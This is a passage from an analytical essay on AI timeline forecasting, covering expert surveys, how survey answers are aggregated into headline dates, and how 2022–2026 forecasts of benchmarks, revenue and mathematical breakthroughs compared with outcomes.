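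### What a failed date implies about the next one

Failed predictions of human-level AI are weak evidence about how much longer it will take to arrive. As long as some people guess too early, there will be failed predictions whenever it arrives. For example, every predicted arrival date before 2032 will have been wrong whether AI arrives in 2032 or 2132. If forecasters said "twenty years" out of habit, their saying it again would be no reason to expect AI in twenty years or to expect it later than that.

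When a predicted date turns out to be wrong, that counts against the reasoning behind it. Many of the first AI researchers believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue played great chess without it. Those researchers also had very little evidence to work from. In 1961, when the field was about five years old, Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704. The mistakes of 1961 don't show whether today's forecasters make good use of the decades of measurements they now have.

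The early optimists could still have made better forecasts from the evidence available to them. Muehlhauser guesses that forty hours of study in the 1960s would have brought his views closer to those of Shannon and Pierce than to those of Simon and Minsky, particularly after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of the field's methods. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. But they drew these lessons from five famous cases, which probably underrepresent cautious forecasts because those rarely become famous.

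The record therefore supports wider ranges of dates more clearly than it supports later dates. Adding twenty years to every new forecast to correct for past hype assumes that forecasters still err in the same direction as they did in the 1960s, and by a similar amount. That assumption needs evidence, because some recent forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress.

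## Surveys of AI researchers and other experts

The predictions in the historical record came from people who chose to publish them. Survey organisers can reduce this selection bias by choosing a group in advance and asking everyone in it the same question, including people who would not otherwise make a public prediction. The resulting dates still depend on how the organisers word the question and combine the answers, and on who replies.

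### The main surveys

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to 549 experts in four groups, and 170 replied. The questionnaire used the older and easier definition of HLMI, which requires a machine to be able to do most human professions. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was between 2040 and 2050, and the median date for a 90% chance was 2075. The largest group of replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, and these specialists tend to give earlier dates than other AI researchers.

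For the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her team invite everyone who has recently published at leading AI venues and whose address they can find. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered two conferences, and the 2023 round covered six venues. All three used the stricter definition, which requires machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by |
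|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 (easier definition) | 170 | 31% | 2040–2050 |
| Expert Survey, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| Expert Survey, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| Expert Survey, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) reports that the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022. But six years had passed, so the expected date hardly moved. It then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, during which companies released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks in both 2022 and 2023, and the expected dates for those moved earlier by only one year on average. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, researchers seem to have revised their forecasts for the distant goal far more than those for the narrower tasks.

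Grace ran the survey again in December 2024, with over 1,000 respondents, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the survey's median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd also reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026.

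### How a survey produces a date

The analysts calculated the 2023 survey's headline date for HLMI, 2047, from respondents' answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's pairs. This distribution is a lopsided curve that starts at the present and extends indefinitely into the future. Its density is proportional to t^(k−1)·e^(−t/θ), where t is the number of years from now, k sets the curve's shape and θ stretches it along the time axis. For each future year, the analysts then averaged the probabilities that all the fitted curves gave for HLMI having arrived by then. That average reaches 50% in 2047.

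Suppose only two people had replied, an optimist and a sceptic. The optimist gives a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 18. The sceptic gives the same three probabilities for 20, 60 and 140 years. A gamma curve with k = 4 and θ = 2.72 is close to the optimist's answers, and one with k = 2 and θ = 36 is close to the sceptic's.

| Years from now | Optimist | Sceptic | Average |
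|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3% | 27% |
| 20 | 93% | 11% | 52% |
| 60 | almost 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 140 | almost 100% | 90% | 95% |

The average reaches 50% after about eighteen and a half years, so a survey taken in 2023 would report a median of about 2042. Averaging the two people's median waits of 10 and 60 years would instead have given 35 years, or 2058. A combined median can also mislead. Neither respondent puts the probability by 2042 near 50%, since the optimist gives about 91% and the sceptic about 9%. The 50% reflects their disagreement, but a reader could easily mistake it for uncertainty that they share.

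Averaging years works poorly in practice because a few respondents give enormous numbers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that, among respondents asked when HLMI would be 50% likely, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310 years. Averaging probabilities limits the influence of these respondents because nobody can give a probability below 0% for any date.

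Another option is to take the median probability for each year. This gives later dates at the near end of the curve, because a minority of optimists no longer raises it, and earlier dates at the far end, because a minority of sceptics no longer lowers it. Adamczewski used the median and also pooled the HLMI answers with answers to the survey's similar question about occupations ("full automation of labour").

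| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, averaged probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published date for full automation was 2116; Adamczewski's calculation gives 2110.) The same replies can therefore yield a headline date of either 2047 or 2073. Adamczewski is moderately confident that pooling the two questions is an improvement, but has very low confidence in the choice of median over mean. The range in the last row is also narrower than in the first, although the respondents' own uncertainty did not change.

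The choice of the gamma distribution mattered much less. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's three answers exactly but not always the third. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that pass through all three points, and the combined result barely changed.

He sensibly recommends that anyone quoting the survey give two points on the curve instead of a single median year. He also reports how much the experts disagreed, which the usual headline leaves out. In his pooled analysis, a quarter of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

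### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI in two ways. They gave half of the respondents three probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half three dates and asked for the probabilities. The two versions should produce the same curve, but the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and after 34 years in the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get the date of 2047.

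The forecasts for tasks and occupations differ even more. In 2023 the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself one complex task, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

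Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain the gap, but they list differences between the two sets of questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some may have expected wars, disasters or regulation to delay full automation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, though they did not necessarily expect this to happen. A delay of seventy years would also require a very long disruption.

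The order of the questions may explain more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon may take the word "all" more seriously than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. When Grace and colleagues sorted the suggested occupations, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, so many AI researchers thought that work close to their own would be among the last to be automated.

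Some respondents may have misread the question. They may have thought that only occupations, not tasks, include physical work, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines instead of when the machines would be feasible. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have been thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, which people would still want a human to do. The question told them to ignore such cases, but they may not have read it closely.

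Another inconsistency is harder to attribute to the general difference between tasks and occupations. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and a 10% chance by 2043. In Adamczewski's tables, the median respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2033 and a 30% chance by 2043. HLMI includes everything an AI researcher does, so it cannot be more likely than AI that can do only that job. The field's forecasts as a whole are therefore inconsistent, although individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions.

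The gaps of 17 and 69 years are both larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift is still informative because Grace's team asks almost identical questions in each round, so a bias in the wording should affect every round about equally. A change between rounds is therefore better evidence of a change in opinion than any one round is of the true date.

Adamczewski found that the HLMI result received far wider coverage than the later date for full automation. Readers who see only the 2047 date for HLMI will think researchers expect AI sooner, and agree more closely, than their answers imply.

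### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The project is due to last three years and returns to the same people, so its organisers can tell whether a change in the average answer reflects changed minds or different respondents.

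The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when its panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, expected AGI. The experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

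Those dates are conditional. The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked for a date, assuming this would happen. Multiplying the two answers gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the unconditional median in the later 2050s. The calculation is rough because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

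It is odd that this date is later than the 2023 survey's 2047, because LEAP's definition is mostly easier to meet than HLMI. It leaves out physical work, allows AI to cost more than people, and lets it fail at a tenth of the tasks. LEAP's experts also answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The definition is stricter only in comparing AI with unusually good professionals, but HLMI would presumably have to beat them too. Much of the difference between the dates probably comes from who was asked, how the question was put and how the answers were combined. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the two surveys that experts had become more sceptical.

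LEAP's repeated questions suggest the opposite. The institute asks panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both in summer 2025 and nine months later, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most people changed their answer by less than one level. In the later round, experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

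LEAP also caused a dispute over how to report its first results. The institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched events. On average, experts answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute at first presented this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

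Critics, including a blogger who writes as titotal, objected that these are different quantities. Every panellist might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", in which case they all expect most of the panel to reject the scenario. Or every panellist might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. The average answer is 23% in both cases, so the survey cannot distinguish them.

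The critics were right, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point and revised both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* gave a simpler account, that the average expert did not believe in Silicon Valley's rapid timeline. The answers do suggest this, since anyone confident of rapid progress would expect most of the panel to recognise it, but they don't give a probability for the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem by asking for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree.

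### Who replies

In 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 85% of those it reached did not take part. If they differ systematically from those who did, the results could be badly wrong however many people replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace says the team tried to reduce this risk by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation, paying respondents and sending reminders. She also cites an analysis of 199 surveys that suggests a response rate of around 10% is typical for a mailing of this size.

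The team then looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did respond expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the other respondents. Correcting for this bias would make the forecast slightly earlier. If 40% of the people invited had studied in Asia, about 34% of the respondents would have, and the correction would make the average date less than a year earlier.

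Such checks cover only traits that the team could look up, so they cannot show whether people who expect AI soon are more eager to answer questions about it. Grace argues that few respondents can have had such a motive, because only 10.3% described the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a defender of the survey adds that non-response distorts comparisons between questions less, such as which tasks AI will master first. That seems right, but it offers little reassurance about the date of HLMI, which is not a comparison.

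Selection matters far more when a survey recruits from a particular community. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group made up largely of junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. In Grace's survey of the wider field, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

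Company leaders are even more optimistic. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Such leaders are worth listening to because they see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to do next. But they are also a self-selected group, since people who doubted that AI would soon be important had less reason to start or join such a company.

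80,000 Hours sensibly notes that AI company leaders have an incentive to exaggerate and have tended to be too optimistic, but have also predicted recent progress more accurately than most other groups. That track record is better evidence of their judgement than their access to unreleased models is.

### What the respondents are expert in

Grace and colleagues say that the people they survey are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. 80,000 Hours points out that someone can publish AI papers by specialising in one kind of algorithm, without having thought much about the direction of the whole field. The date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also depends on how much investors will spend, how many chips factories can make and what governments will allow, and work on image recognition, for example, gives a researcher no special knowledge of these.

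Two groups of forecasters who had proved their skill on events a year or two away gave dates for AGI that differed by almost two decades. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an outstanding record, gave a 25% chance by about 2029. Both groups used the definition from Metaculus's harder AGI question. The release of ChatGPT between the two exercises accounts for part of the difference. Samotsvety's members had also studied AI much more closely, which could mean that they knew more or that people already impressed by AI had joined the team.

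By the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters and experts differed by only three years in their forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Surveys of experts in other subjects have settled less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* describes a 2026 survey that asked foreign-policy specialists about frontier AI in 2035. They disagreed on almost everything, though nearly all thought that its future capabilities were highly uncertain.

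Agreement between experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. Suppose each of n forecasters makes an error with variance σ², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With 2,778 forecasters, the sample size of the 2023 survey, and no correlation, averaging removes almost all of the error. With a correlation of only 0.2, the average is no better than that of five independent forecasters, and adding another 10,000 people would make practically no difference. The 2023 survey's large sample therefore measures precisely what AI researchers believe, but it cannot remove a mistake they share.

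Researchers' errors are probably correlated, because they read the same papers, use the same models and see the same headlines. The thirteen-year shift in their forecasts after ChatGPT looks like thousands of people reacting to one public event, which outsiders could see equally well. The eleven-year difference between the forecasts of researchers educated in Asia and those educated elsewhere also suggests that people absorb expectations from those around them. LEAP has a similar problem, because the institute publishes the panel's forecasts and members can read them before the next round. When the superforecasters moved closer to the experts, they may have been responding to nine months of progress in AI or to the experts' answers.

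AI researchers do not even know one another's opinions well. In 2023, 44% of those questioned said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, and only 10% said "a lot". Yet when Grace's team asked one group how likely HLMI was within twenty years, more than 15% answered 4% or lower, and a similar share answered 75% or higher.

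## Forecasts that have come due

Since 2022, several groups have made written forecasts about AI that have now come due. None of these forecasts was about superhuman AI itself. Most were about a test score, a company's revenue or an opinion-poll figure a few years ahead at most, because these can be checked against a published number without much argument.

### Test scores

Between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting contests, and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities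 that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
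| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did badly on these questions and the superforecasters did worse. If the four results had been independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on language models improving faster than people expected. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

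Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. The typical participant did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

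A second test used forecasters who were much more impressed by AI. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked its newsletter readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. The 421 who answered were mostly the junior professionals with short timelines described in the previous section, although Ajeya Cotra came third. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks.

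| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

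This is a good record for a year in which some scores more than doubled. The group clearly overestimated only the software repair score, where some respondents expected companies to train their models specifically for the test. It underestimated the hacking score the most. Many respondents had thought companies would avoid publishing a high score that might bring extra scrutiny. The close match on RE-Bench may be partly luck, because the final figure came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had yet tested two strong rivals.

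LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, was less accurate on some of the same topics. The careers writer Benjamin Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest group had therefore made a better forecast at least seven months earlier. Part of the later jump may come from changes to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If faulty problems had been lowering models' scores, correcting them would have raised the scores with no gain in ability.

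Progress in competitive programming also quickly outpaced the panel's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd puts the best result at 53% by the end of 2025, though the benchmark's problems change over time, which makes scores on different sets hard to compare.

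In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete with a given success rate. For an 80% success rate, the best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3. The institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

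Tallies made before a deadline exaggerate the share of forecasts that were too slow. Suppose one person predicts a record score of 30% by December and another predicts 90%. If the score reaches 50% in May, the first forecast has already proved too slow, but the second can't be judged too fast until December, so a count made in the meantime would include only the first error. This matters for Todd's comparison, published in October 2026, because several of its forecasts were for the end of that year. A forecast for 2030 that AI had passed by 2026 was still too slow.

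### The mathematics forecasts

The least accurate forecasts were about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them before AI systems became useful in research.

In Grace's survey of December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this rank was about 2054. A median date alone does not give the chance of an early success. But if a forecaster assumes a constant annual chance and sees an even chance of success within thirty years, the chance within the first two years is about 4.5%.

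In 2025, LEAP asked an easier question, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. The median expert gave 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median of 60% by 2040, which suggests that the median expert's probability would reach 50% in the later 2030s. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, but the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027.

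The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) set a harder test, because the AI had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the proof. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the best human and AI forecasters that summer gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the problems before the end of the year.

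In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Todd thinks AI seems to have solved it, but notes that formal validation could take several years. The Metaculus question may also stay open for some time because of its condition about publication.

The 5% forecast from the summer was not necessarily a mistake. It covered only about half a year, and a constant 5% chance every six months adds up to about a 50% chance of a solution within seven years. Compared with the survey's date of 2054, this suggests that forecasters' expected date had become about two decades earlier in eighteen months. The comparison is rough because different people answered different questions. Still, forecasters seem to have changed their expectations in the right direction, but by too little.

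Todd attributes his mistake to two things. He did not expect AI to master FrontierMath so fast, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight. The second reason was respectable, and many sceptics of AI shared it. It also seems to have been difficult to tell, while making a forecast, that this question was unusually hard. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer suggested that one solved problem out of seven was little evidence to base a forecast on. The superforecaster replied that the question "didn't feel harder to forecast" than the others, but admitted that only the results could show how hard it had been.

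A few people expected the result. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a prediction in July 2025 that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Others were too early. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, according to the blogger jessicata, who scores public predictions about AI every year. When the deadline passed, his Brier score was 0.36, against 0.0025 for anyone who had said 5%. OpenAI published its solution nine months later. McLau was much closer to the date than the AI researchers who expected to wait until 2054, but he scored worse than they would have on a question that closed at the end of 2025.

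### Revenue, risk and public concern

People care more about what AI does outside tests than about test scores, and the AI Digest group's record there was mixed. The group expected the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income multiplied up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

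LEAP's superforecasters made a similar mistake a year later. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which depicted unusually fast progress, set its leading company's revenue too low. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

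The AI Digest group overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. It expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The share was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4% a year earlier. Some respondents had expected job losses and concern about AI safety to cause a surge. As Epoch AI suspects, most respondents probably gave the question little thought and picked a small round number. But they were also following AI closely and may have assumed that others were too.

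Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the rating for acting autonomously would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge accuracy with much confidence. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category, which shows that forecasters of such ratings have to predict a company's policies as well as its technology.

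Changes in the wider economy have been closer to expectations. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. He and most others also expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by 2026, and there has been none. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. His remark fits the employment figures but is hard to reconcile with the revenue, because when customers increase their spending fivefold, they usually find the product more useful than before.

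The mixed results are a reason not to bring all technology forecasts forward on the assumption that forecasters are too cautious. The participants in the 2022 tournament who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology. For 2024, the median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, sixty times the actual amount. Any correction for caution would have to apply only to AI, and perhaps only to forecasts of its test scores and revenue.

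### What company leaders predicted

Todd's article compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself over eighteen months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI researchers did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks someone who heard company leaders promise a development in six months, and expected it in six to eighteen months, would have done "pretty well".

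This is a surprisingly favourable verdict on people who sell AI, and there are reasons to discount it. Todd is judging informal remarks, which seldom include a probability or a precise definition, so a sympathetic reader can often find a sense in which they came true. He also scores himself, and in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, a view that rapid progress tends to support. But he reports his own failures frankly. Of the five formal forecasts he assesses, three are within his stated range and two were much too slow.

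By contrast, most of the predictions about 2025 that Jessicata checked had overestimated AI. In 2024 Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which she marks as mostly false. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which she marks as false. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best score was 37.2%. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and found that four had failed. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true.

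The two verdicts can both be right. Jessicata points out that her list has a selection effect, much like the one in older collections of public predictions. The forecasts also cover different subjects. Panels have mainly underestimated benchmarks and revenue, while many of the failed public predictions were about AI replacing workers or surpassing people. Leaders may well predict their next model's scores accurately but misjudge how soon it will do somebody's job.

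The dispute over Amodei's prediction about code shows how hard such remarks are to score. Readers disagreed over whether he meant lines of code or economically important code, and whether he meant the whole industry or only companies like his own. He later said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this. The article also corrects a common misquotation in his favour, since he said only that in twelve months AI "may be" writing essentially all code. It criticises his reluctance to admit a miss more than the miss itself. That seems the right priority, because listeners cannot learn how much to discount a forecaster's next prediction if he never concedes an error.

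Company leaders have an incentive to exaggerate, because an exciting forecast attracts investors and staff now and being late does the company little harm afterwards. This makes their forecasts likely to lean consistently towards early dates, as Todd found, though it does not make them false.

His rule of thumb might also work for longer promises, but it could be extended to them in two ways. Leaders' promises could take up to a year longer than stated, or up to three times as long. Both versions give a limit of 18 months for a six-month promise, so promises of that length can't show which is right. In 2025 Anthropic said it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, roughly two years ahead. The first version would move the latest date to early 2028, and the second would move it to 2031.

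### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and they have become good at it very quickly. Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20 points per question, a wider gap than in late 2024. In spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a gap of 0.26 points that summer, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

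Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In August, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since worked with a company that makes forecasting bots, so he has an interest in their success, but the leaderboard is public.

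Another test, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, mixes computer-generated questions based on data such as share prices with questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, made by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from markets and websites, which more often need judgement about one-off events.

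The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure, and that developers can now prepare their systems for the kinds of data question involved. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so its criticism should be treated with caution, but the institute also acknowledges the problem with the old human answers. The Metaculus contests avoid that problem because everyone forecasts the same events at the same time.

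Good bots could make it practical to forecast thousands of questions about AI, but so far they seem to make the same mistake as people. Alexander calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly", in which methods that work elsewhere fail and the best people and machines underestimate progress every year. The 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem came from both people and bots. Bots have also been weaker on conditional questions, such as how a law would change the chance of some later event, and governments ask many such questions about AI. Some experts doubt that the anomaly is real. Their doubt is reasonable, because the misses span only a few years and all stem from faster progress in the same kind of model, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent misses would.

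### From one-year questions to superintelligence

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on questions covering one to three years with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-range accuracy did not favour either camp's view of the longer term. This makes a strong link unlikely, but a weak one could have been missed, because 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events, give only a rough measure of anyone's skill.

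The AI Digest survey had a similar result. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

The reason is probably that the two camps disagree mostly about something the questions did not test. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who then expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expected to wait several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much progress towards AGI they infer from a higher benchmark score. Both could have predicted FrontierMath's 40% exactly and still disagreed about AGI, because Lifland would have taken the score as a step towards machines that can do research, and Erdil as evidence that machines are good at problems with checkable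 answers.

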